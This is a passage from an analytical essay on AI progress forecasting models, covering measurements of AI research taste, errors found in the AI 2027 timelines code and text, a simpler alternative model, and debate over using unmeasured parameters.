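The main test in *TasteVal* comes closest to measuring T directly. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight research problems, such as improving training data or fine-tuning a model. One example, which they published because it is not part of the test, is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The procedure separates taste from coding:

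1. The model under test describes an experiment in words.
2. A second AI, the same one for every model and person, writes the code and runs it on a single GPU.
3. The model under test reads the results and describes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or five days have passed.
4. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much GPU time the model and a human expert needed to reach the same score on hidden test data.

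If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. This fits the variable in the AI Futures Model well. In the Jones law, doubling T while X stays the same halves the time to reach any level of software efficiency.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then.

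The result is hard to place on the model's scale, because nobody knows where the best of a few experts falls among all researchers. Opus 5.5 is two standard deviations above the median researcher if the experts' standard equals the median, and five above if it equals the 99.9th percentile. In either case, AI has passed the median researcher's taste far earlier than the model implies. In the model with Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI matches the taste of the median researcher at an AI company in about May 2030.

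The simplest explanation is that the problems are easier for AI than real frontier research because they come with a clear score and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. In the best human runs, people measured how much results varied by luck and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

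None of the 540 classified model solutions contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human solutions, so this isn't evidence of a gap in taste between models and humans on these problems. It does suggest that careful adaptation helps more than invention in solving them.

The recent acceleration also depends on the measure. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear change of pace. Once a model beats the expert's best score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it did so, so the three-month doubling shows that models are reaching expert results faster, not that they are exceeding them by more.

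The procedure measures tactical taste on this set of problems and is explicit enough to repeat as new models appear. The multiplier is still a proxy for tactical taste in research at an AI company. Outsiders cannot check the published values on the same problems because Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret to stop developers from training on them.

### The measured slope in the model

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model. They found that the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index since December 2025, whereas Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings imply about 8 points per doubling. Replacing his value with theirs raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

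The change is large because Kokotajlo's settings were already close to the threshold. But the 95% interval for the measured value runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the data do not rule out his figure. Before the break in the trend, a doubling took 15.7 points, and using that value would have lowered the probability instead of raising it. The forecast therefore depends on whether the rapid progress, which has lasted less than a year, continues.

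The same measurement affects the calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which found that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining but left taste for later work. If better taste produces more progress from the same experiment compute, the feedback loop is stronger. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that in a lab where AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress would sustain itself across most of that paper's range of assumptions. If people still took a third of research spending, progress would sustain itself only in some cases, and never when experiments took more than about 30%.

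Both calculations extend a result about tactical taste to a larger quantity. For the AI Futures Model, Jaffe and Sherburn assume that the parts of taste they did not test, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve at the same rate. Results for Claude Opus 4.8 give a reason to doubt this. It had a multiplier of 0.84 as a designer of experiments in *TasteVal*, close to the expert standard, but the original authors rejected its papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. These results only show a difference in level at one point in time, so strategic taste could still be improving just as fast from a lower base.

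Testing research taste would require giving several generations of models the same compute and letting them choose their own problems, with human researchers for comparison. It would then require measuring how much each line of work reduced the compute needed to train later models. Such a test would take far longer than 40 hours of GPU time, because the value of a research direction may become clear only after other researchers have built on it.

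## Where model code departed from its written description

Tests of research taste concern Romer's second link, between a variable and something a person can observe. His first link, between the word and the symbol, is easier to check when the model is a computer program, because a reader can compare how the code calculates a quantity with the written description.

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, examined the code of the *AI 2027* timelines model. The text that came with the model contained almost no equations, so titotal worked them out from the code, which was about 300 lines long. The fullest reply, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, concedes some points and rejects most of the others.

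Text and code can disagree for different reasons:

- Coding error: the program does something its authors did not intend.
- Omission: the program does what its authors intended, or what they assumed without noticing, but they left it out of the text.
- Change of meaning: a word stands for one thing in the text, or in ordinary use, and for another in the code.

The timelines model had two versions, both forecasting the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version extends METR's trend in time horizons until they are long enough for such an AI. The other version, which the forecasters preferred, starts from a benchmark and adds estimated times for the remaining steps.

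### The benchmark fit

The benchmark is RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research engineering tasks. The forecasters fitted a logistic curve to the best AI scores to predict when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human's score. A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, which they set at 2.0 on average.

When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data as well, the curve had almost levelled off at the latest score. This fit, though not a serious forecast, showed that the data could not determine the ceiling, so the forecasters had to choose it themselves. They wrote that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25, where a change of 0.25 moves the date by about half a year. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach a score of 1.5. The forecasters defend their choice as an estimate based on METR's paper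 and on scores that people had already achieved, and have added that their claim about the ceiling making little difference applies only to the range they tested.

None of this mattered to the simulation, because the fitted curve never enters it. Each forecaster typed in a range of dates instead.

| Source of the date | 80% range for reaching 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit | early 2026 to early 2027 |
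| Eli Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Nikola Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |

At first, titotal called this probably the clearest falsehood in the document, believing that the forecasters had left the typed-in dates out of the text, but the dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section. In a correction, titotal apologized for the word "falsehood" but still thought the text implied that the model used the fit's output.

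The AI Futures Project disagrees. It points out that the two forecasters' dates could not have differed if both had come from one fit. The text also gave a reason for adjusting the fit. METR had reported no new RE-Bench record in the first quarter of 2025, so the curve probably rose slightly too fast. A careful reader could therefore have noticed the adjustment. But this reason supports dates later than the fitted ones, and Jurkovic's range is earlier at both ends. The problem is an omission, since the text did not show how little the inputs depended on the curve. The forecasters have added a sentence about this. They also basically agree that the RE-Bench step had no point, which they attribute partly to a lack of time, and their next model does not include it.

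The same version of the model defined "time horizon" differently from METR, but this became clear only in the forecasters' reply to titotal, who had plotted the model's horizons against METR's data and found a poor match. The forecasters answered that the two are not comparable, because this version measures a task's length by the time a top expert needs, while METR timed people who were less expert. Experts work faster, so this definition gives an AI a shorter horizon, perhaps by a factor of five. The simpler version of the model used METR's definition, so the term had two meanings in one document. The forecasters have since explained the difference in their text.

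### Exponential growth in adjusted months

The forecasters gave a 45% probability to time horizons growing faster than exponentially and 10% to slower growth. Most of the remaining runs used what they called exponential growth, with the horizon doubling every 4.5 months in the median case.

These are not calendar months. The code counts in "2024 months", the amount of progress that AI made per month in 2024, and then converts them to calendar time. If V is the factor by which AI speeds up research on algorithms, the conversion is

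speed of progress = (V + 1)/2

The 1 stands for the growth of compute, which AI does not speed up in the model. A doubling takes 4.3 calendar months when V is 1.1, 2.25 months when V is 3 (where the speed of progress is 2), and less than a month when V reaches 8.5, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder. The "exponential" horizon therefore grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

The forecasters used "exponential" to mean that each doubling takes the same increase in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, whereas the word would ordinarily mean that each doubling takes the same amount of calendar time. They accept that this could confuse readers and have added the words "before taking into account AI R&D automation". Readers would naturally compare the model with METR's published trend, which is exponential in calendar time. Even titotal first took the exponential branch to be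 METR's own curve, which doubles about every seven months. The branch instead extends the forecasters' estimate of the current, faster pace, and they have clarified that as well.

### Why the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months

For the faster branch, the text gave a rule in words: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T0, the second takes 0.9 × T0, the third 0.9² × T0, and so on. The time for n doublings is

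t = T0 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1))

The part in brackets is a geometric series. Multiplying it by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and the last, so a tenth of the series equals 1 − 0.9^n. Therefore

t = T0 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1

As n increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so t approaches T0/0.1. With T0 at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The table starts from the model's initial horizon of 15 minutes, leaves out research speedups, and counts 2,000 working hours per year.

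| Doublings | Time horizon | Months, if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months, if each takes 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 15.5 | 18 |
| 10 | about 1.5 months | 29.3 | 45 |
| 16 | about 8 years | 36.7 | 72 |
| 30 | about 134,000 years | 43.1 | 135 |
| infinitely many | infinite | 45 | never |

Under this rule, the forecast depends little on the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years, which is 80 times as long. That difference delays the superhuman coder by less than eight months if doubling times shrink, compared with more than two years if they stay constant.

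Solving the formula for the horizon gives

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

with t in months. After 45 months the number in brackets is negative, and the formula no longer has a real-number answer. When titotal asked what it predicted for 2030, the result was a complex number. The program never gets that far, because it stops extending the curve once the horizon is long enough. titotal accepted that such a curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for choosing it over other curves that grow faster than exponentially. Two of them, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted METR's data about equally well. One had an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other had a horizon of a few months.

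The starting horizon does not appear in T0/0.1. An AI that starts with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes needs about 36 more doublings, but it still reaches a ten-year horizon after 44.8 months, compared with 36.9. When a Reddit user made this change in the model's code, the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

The forecasters reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. They think how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so doublings before the horizon reached 15 minutes must have taken longer than 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would have needed about 16 years for its next doubling, and its horizon would have become infinite only after 163 years.

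This reply deals with the nanosecond example. But because the program treats the starting horizon and the first doubling time as separate inputs, the text should have warned users to change them together. The 10% was the same in every run, and titotal found no explanation of why the forecasters chose it. This figure determines when the horizon becomes infinite, which happens after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%. Lifland treated the figure as uncertain in a revised model that he dated May 2025.

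He also withdrew one of the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. The forecasters had counted the fact that companies now release models sooner after training them as evidence of an accelerating trend, but it is more likely to be evidence against one. If a company finishes two models 12 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only six months apart. A chart by release date then makes progress look twice as fast as it was.

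### Running the speedup formula backwards

To forecast how much AI would speed up research, the forecasters estimated V at the start of the simulation and at the arrival of the superhuman coder. The program filled in the values between. With Lifland's medians, the formula in the code was

V = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x

where x is 0 at the start and 1 when AI has made all the progress it needs.

The formula can also be applied to years before 2025, where x is negative. Using Jurkovic's settings, titotal found that it gave a speedup of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing progress down. Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster from 2022 to 2024. The starting value of 1.1 came from this estimate, which the formula's result for 2022 contradicts. titotal calculated that for V to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, a superhuman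 coder could speed up research by a factor of only 1.17.

The forecasters explain the result as a bug. Lifland had meant the program to interpolate the excess over 1:

V = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x

In this version, V approaches 1 in the distant past and never falls below it. Lifland chose this version because he thought doubling the percentage gain from AI would be about equally hard at any level.

| Progress made (x) | V in the published code | V as Lifland intended |
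|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both formulas pass through the two values the forecasters estimated, so nobody could have found the mistake by checking the inputs. Between those values, the published code gave AI too much influence on research in the years before the superhuman coder. Correcting the error delays the median date by nine months in the simpler version of the model.

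The formula in the code counts as an error because Lifland says he intended a different one. The written description was too vague to show which formula he meant. The best evidence the forecasters offer of his intent is that the original code stored each speedup as its excess over 1, which would have been a strange choice for the formula the program used. If the description had included an equation, readers could have seen the problem without running the code.

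The forecasters then tested the corrected formula on earlier models. Before looking at its output, they collected six people's estimates of how much those models had sped up research. The output roughly matches the estimates. But the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the project, and nobody had measured the speedups, so the match shows only that the formula now fits what people involved in the project believed about the past.

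A comparison with METR's measurements is more informative. After the correction, the faster-than-exponential branch fitted past time horizons much better, but the exponential branch fitted the earliest ones worse. The forecasters had not made this comparison before publication, and they attribute the good fit largely to luck. They also give little weight to the oldest data points, which come from a different set of very short tasks.

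V also changed meaning between the forecasters' estimate and the program, as they describe in an appendix to their reply. They had estimated the 1.1 relative to research without any AI, but the program applied it to progress measured in 2024 months. They estimated that AI was already speeding up research by a factor of 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024. If the factor was 1.05, the gain since then was only about 5%, but the program counted it as 10%.

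### A graph from outside the model

The *AI 2027* website illustrated its forecast with a curve of rising time horizons. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the simulations used 10%. When titotal asked about the curve, Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced it and that he had meant it to give only a rough sense of the forecast. The chart also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two earliest models in METR's data, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

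Meanwhile, people had begun judging new evidence against the curve. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote that OpenAI's newest models were on the faster curve the project had predicted. Kokotajlo wrote that new data seemed consistent with the prediction, but warned that it was far too early to tell.

The forecasters agree that they should have plotted a real run of the model or labelled the curve more clearly. Lifland had planned to plot a real run but ran out of time. The forecasters think titotal exaggerates the mistake's importance, because they never claimed that the model had generated the curve and most people who saw it would have assumed it showed the course of the story.

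While preparing their reply, they found a coding error in the curve. The code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, when they had meant to do this for each doubling of the horizon itself. If horizons are counted in seconds, doubling a horizon of 8 seconds gives 16 seconds, but doubling its logarithm gives 64 seconds, and doubling the logarithm again gives 68 minutes. The graph had this error in addition to the omission about where the curve came from.

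The forecasters add that the mistake made their case look weaker. In 2025 the published curve was higher than a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. A new AI that landed on the curve was therefore ahead of the model's path, and comparing it with that path would have given stronger evidence of rapid progress. They are right about the direction of the error, but a result well above the model's path is evidence of faster progress and does not support the model.

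### How far the forecast moved

The AI Futures Project, which had offered to pay for useful criticism, gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Addressing all their points, along with a few smaller improvements the project made itself, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. Fixing the interpolation bug accounted for nine months of that 27-month shift. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

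In December 2025 the project reported that its forecasters had made another mistake, unintentionally leaving diminishing returns to research out of the old model. Under the Jones law, the effect of a research speedup on growth should have faded over time. Suppose software efficiency had been growing threefold per year, and b is again 0.65. If research effort suddenly doubles and then keeps growing at its old rate, software efficiency grows twice as fast at first. Half of the extra growth disappears within about seven months, and after two years the growth rate is only 14% above normal.

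*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* compares the old and new models at their median settings, using the old model's faster-than-exponential branch. The forecast date for the superhuman coder moves from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The paper attributes about two of these five years to diminishing returns and lower speedups before full coding automation. The interpolation bug explains half of the reduction in speedups, and a more pessimistic choice of method explains the other half. New parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the treatment of experiment compute as an input to research each add about one year.

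| Case | Kind | Effect of the correction on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench fit | Omission | None, because only the text changed |
| "Exponential" growth | Change of meaning | None, because only the text changed |
| Speedup interpolation | Coding error | Nine months later |
| Speedup relative to 2024 | Change of meaning | No separate figure |
| Published graph | Omission and coding error | None, because the graph was not part of the model |
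| Diminishing returns | Omission | Part of a two-year delay |

The discrepancies that did not change the forecast could still mislead readers about how much evidence supported it. A reader who believed that the RE-Bench dates came from a fitted curve, or that new models had confirmed the simulation, would have trusted the result more than the inputs justified. The forecasters deny claiming that their forecast was as well supported as a physics model, but they have added a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

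The forecasters defend their reliance on guessed inputs. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about how soon AI will change the profession, even if they refuse to put a number on it. Since the data cannot settle the question, the forecasters think a model with guessed inputs is better than a guess alone, partly because others can then find its mistakes. They also prefer to include a poorly measured influence in the model rather than adjust the result for it by intuition.

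One such input is the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier, which Lifland set mainly from his own judgements of difficulty. These implied that each doubling takes 7% less effective compute than the last as time horizons grow from hours to weeks, but 30% less from weeks to years. The new model allows only one rate, and he chose a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data poorly. Readers who disagree with this number can still see where it came from. The case for using guessed inputs depends on such disclosure, which the original RE-Bench section did not fully provide.

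### Gaps in the successor's documentation

The forecasters agreed that their original write-up was inadequate. The problem got worse for a while. Lifland's revised version, posted on the website in June 2025, added labour pools and a stock of past research, but the text lacked most of the new equations when titotal examined it.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has far more documentation, including an interactive website with a diagram and an explanation of each part, but it was still hard to check as a whole. Kwa could not find all the equations in one place or an index of the variables, and some equations were hidden in drop-down menus. He asked Claude to collect them, but parts of its summary were undefined, possibly because it could not read everything on the page. He had to talk to two of the forecasters for about an hour before he understood the model well enough to write his own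 list of equations. One of the developers pointed out that this list still lacked the model's upper limits on research taste. The developers had published the missing pieces, but readers had to find and assemble them.

Kwa exposed another gap between the description and the code when he found that d, the setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, also changes the length of takeoff. He had understood from the text that time horizon matters only in the model's first stage, before the Automated Coder.

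To test whether slower compute growth after a later start explains the whole effect, a developer delayed the milestone in two ways:

| Change | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings get easier more slowly (factor of 0.99) | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |

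He first took the equal lengths as confirmation, then added the correction that both settings also change the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The model fits its automation curve to that requirement, so a higher requirement moves the curve to the right and makes it less steep. Coding automation then improves more slowly during takeoff.

The test cannot separate the two explanations, because settings that lead to the same date for the Automated Coder also imply the same requirement. Separating them would require changing only compute growth while keeping the requirement fixed. The developer guessed that compute growth matters more, but had not checked. The written description was accurate about time horizon itself, which has no direct effect after the first stage, but it omitted the setting's indirect effect. The developer noticed one of the two routes for that effect only after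 a reader asked.

The model allocates fixed percentages of a company's compute to training, experiments and automated coders, but it distributes people and compute among coding tasks optimally. Kwa also asked why the model does not assume optimal allocation throughout.

Halstead, one of the developers, replied that he had been unsure what "best" should mean. If a company wants the strongest possible AI system at the end of the year, it should spend all its compute on experiments at first, then switch entirely to training on a certain date. But a schedule of such deadlines seemed unnatural to him, and solving for the best split of compute between experiments and training could make the model much more complicated.

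Halstead suggested a simpler check, which is to calculate, for any date in a simulation, how many extra chips for experiments would make up for losing one chip that runs automated coders. If the company divides its chips well, the answer is always one. If the answer were one half, the company could make faster progress with the same total by moving chips from coding to experiments. Halstead expected that the answer in the model would not be one.

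The fixed percentages are a simplification, but the code matches the developers' description. The developers had not worked out how much progress the simulated company loses by keeping the split fixed. The loss could grow during takeoff, when the number of chips and the abilities of automated coders change quickly while the percentages stay the same. Halstead thought this would be easy to check and that he should probably do it.

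## The dispute over keeping unmeasured variables

Better documentation lets readers see which inputs are guesses, but people still disagree about whether forecasters should use them at all. The AI Futures forecasters keep them, titotal thinks nobody should act on a model that depends on them, and Kwa built a smaller model that needs fewer guesses.

### The case for including guesses

Leaving a factor out of a model amounts to assuming that its effect is zero. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's post introducing the December model, similarly argues that extending METR's time horizon trend in a straight line is correct only if the effects of AI's help with research and of slower growth in compute and staff are tiny or happen to cancel out. The *AI 2027* timelines model had the same kind of gap because it left out compute for experiments.

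Guesses in a model are also easier to examine than guesses in someone's head. A forecaster who relies on intuition has to weigh the same influences, but nobody else can see the weights. On the project's website, readers who think a value is wrong can replace it and see how much the forecast date changes. In December 2025 Kokotajlo, one of the model's makers, wrote that he had lengthened his timelines because he mostly trusted the model, even though it clashed with his intuitive sense of where AI was heading.

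The alternatives to models with unmeasured variables also have problems. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Forecasters could instead extrapolate AI companies' observable revenue. Revenue of $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion, most of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. But nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI, so this method also requires guessing an end point. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore defended the *AI 2027* timelines model as the "least bad" one available and challenged critics to produce a better one.

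### The case against relying on them

titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before people base decisions on it. The more adjustable parameters a model has, the less a good match supports it. A straight line has two, so a dozen data points can easily show that it is wrong, but a model with a dozen parameters can match almost any dozen points. When the data don't determine a parameter, the forecaster picks a value that seems reasonable. The output then partly reflects the forecaster's opinion, though the calculations make it look like independent evidence.

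The "least bad" defence doesn't answer this because, as a commenter pointed out, the best available model could still be too weak to use. Lifland agreed that a model's absolute usefulness matters and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

titotal also worked out what shrinking doubling times imply for very long tasks. With the *AI 2027* model's median settings, the time horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even before the model adds any speedup from AI research. Compute, data and staff would hardly change in five weeks, so it is unclear what would cause the improvement. This is a stronger objection to the reasoning behind the rule than to the forecast itself, because the simulations stop long before that, at ten years with Lifland's setting.

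*AI 2027*'s defenders think titotal asks for too much. Mowshowitz argues in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal in several places demands too close a match with past data. Lifland objects that titotal's advice to make plans robust to extreme uncertainty is hard to apply without numbers. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years gives it a 1% chance within ten years. Someone equally unsure who puts some weight on what AI company researchers expect gives it a much higher chance and should act differently. In AI policy, a robust plan may not exist. A person who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy, while one who expects it in 30 years might first build expertise, and a compromise could work badly in both cases.

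Which side is right depends on the decision the model is meant to inform. A rough model can help when the decision depends only on whether AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years, but estimating whether it will arrive in 2028 or 2032 requires inputs that nobody has measured.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa accepts the general structure of the AI Futures Model but thinks that its complexity makes it harder to understand and more sensitive to its assumptions. The model has 33 parameters. The alternative that METR published in February 2026 has eight, and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. It has no time horizon and no separate variable for research taste:

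dS/dt = S^(1−b) × R, with R = (L/(1−f))^a × C^z

f = 1/(1 + (E_half/(C × S))^v)

The first line is the Jones law, which relates research output R to human labour L and compute C. The second gives the share f of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. E_half is the effective compute at which the share is 50%, and v sets how quickly the share rises from there. The share is 73% when effective compute is e^(1/v) times E_half.

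| Input | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency S, January 2026 | 5-fold per year |
| Share of tasks automated (f), January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, a/(a+z) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, a+z | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding ideas (b) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour (L) | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% per year |
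| Compute (C) | 2.6-fold per year until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa doesn't need to estimate E_half separately, because the share automated in January 2026 determines it. The simulation draws each uncertain input independently from a triangular distribution, which peaks at one value and falls in a straight line to each end of the range. The median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032 (he gives both "mid-2032" and "late 2032").

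Kwa made three deliberately cautious assumptions: AI never automates every task, doing more of the automated tasks cannot make up for the others, and time horizons do not grow faster than exponentially. But his formula for R makes the forecast earlier, because it sets no limit on what compute can achieve with a fixed amount of labour. Lifland rejected the formula because it implies that infinite compute would produce infinite progress. Kwa finds this less implausible, and replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters, too little to affect the result much.

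### Two uncertainties in place of many

The smaller model drops several unmeasured quantities, including the time horizon an Automated Coder needs and the rate at which doublings get easier. Two other quantities now represent much of what those did: the rate of algorithmic progress and the link from effective compute to automation. Kwa names these two as the key uncertainties.

A simplified calculation shows how much the timeline depends on these two variables. Suppose f starts at 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range. The ratio of automated to remaining work, f/(1−f), is then 0.6. For f to reach 99%, the ratio must rise to 99, a 165-fold increase. This requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 165^(1/v), which is about 2 million if 1/v is 2.85, the middle of its range. If compute grows 2.6-fold and software efficiency 5-fold per year, effective compute grows 13-fold per year, and f reaches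 99% in 5.7 years. The table gives the number of years from January 2026 for other values.

| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | S grows 3-fold per year | 5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times as much | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 17 times | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 67 times | 10.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

Kwa's median date is later than the middle value implies, partly because his compute growth slows after 2029.

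In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, 1/v and b have the largest effects. But b also depends on how fast software efficiency (S) has grown. Under steady growth, b is the growth rate of R divided by that of S. At the midpoints of his ranges, and without help from AI, b would be about 0.73 if S grew 3-fold per year, 0.5 if it grew 5-fold and 0.35 if it grew 10-fold. Much of his range for b therefore reflects disagreement about algorithmic progress.

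Kwa's uncertain quantities are easier to investigate than a century-long time horizon. To estimate v, he suggests repeating uplift studies over several years, counting how many tasks AI takes over each year, or giving older models the work people now give to newer ones. But these methods can cover only the part of the curve AI has already passed. The forecast assumes that the curve keeps its shape, so that going from 90% to 99% takes about as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as going from 50% to 90%.

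He also can't check the model by running it on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025, and the effect of that automation is the main thing the model adds. A run starting in 2015 would have f close to zero for ten years, so it could test the Jones law but not v or the feedback loop.

Leaving out research taste also limits what the model can forecast. Kwa treats early taste as part of the planning that coding involves and ignores later taste, so he presents the model as a forecast of timelines, not takeoff. If recent gains in saving compute through better experiments carry over to real research, taste could speed up progress well before 99% automation, in which case omitting it would also affect the date he forecasts.

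### Conditions for an unobserved variable

Scientists often use variables that they cannot observe directly. In the early 1900s, when some still doubted that atoms existed, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. The methods drew on phenomena as different as the jitter of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet they gave nearly the same number.

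His example suggests two conditions for keeping an unobserved variable in a forecast. Several independent measurements should constrain its value, and it should predict something that nobody used to set that value.

Coding uplift comes close to justifying its place in the models. Randomized trials, staff surveys and counts of code all provide estimates, but trials underrepresent the developers who depend most on AI, some survey respondents exaggerate, and counts include code of little value. Estimates for 2026 range from just above 1× to 4×, which constrains uplift only loosely, but the variable still leads to testable predictions. Kokotajlo's August 2026 values are an uplift of 2×, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. They imply an uplift of about 6.3× by August 2027, compared with about 4.3× if the excess doubled every seven months. A company could distinguish these rates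 by repeatedly asking the same people the same survey question, as long as any exaggeration stayed constant.

The time horizon that an Automated Coder needs meets neither condition. Forecasters have chosen values from about a year to more than a century, and no measurement narrows that range because no Automated Coder exists. If one were built, researchers might be able to work out the number, but forecasters would no longer need it to predict the milestone.

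The AI Futures Project's forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizon agree with one another, which resembles Perrin's result. But their agreement is much weaker evidence, because the same forecasters chose or modelled the end point to which each method extrapolates.

### What moved the forecasts

Changes to the modelling caused most of the three-to-five-year shift between the AI Futures Project's two models. In the project's breakdown of the five-year case, only about 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than predicted under the old settings.

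Monte Carlo simulation cannot capture errors in the equations, because it varies only the parameters. Lifland allowed for such errors by adjusting the forecast himself, setting his own median at 2030 when the old model's output was December 2028. For takeoff, Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to build the model currently matter more than evidence about the parameters.

New data played a larger part in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons since 2024, so both shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, without a similar measurement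 to support it, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the milestone about six months earlier.

In August the dates moved only slightly, but the AI Futures Project changed the model again. The model now simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also raised by about 10% his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. This was a rare case of new measurements changing a takeoff parameter.

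The project's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. One reason is that effective compute is undefined until someone chooses a metric for equal capability. Readers can compare the new numbers with published scores, but the model still calculates effective compute. It then converts the result to index points by assuming that each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points.

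### What grading AI 2027 can test

Forecasters can also learn from their past predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by early 2026.

| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
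| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Averaged over categories, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the old model that matches the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as in the incorrectly drawn graph.

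By August 2026 the project's estimate of the overall pace was 70% to 90%. The forecasters turn this into a date by stretching the time between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and its Automated Coder at the start of 2027:

arrival = 2025.25 + 1.75/pace

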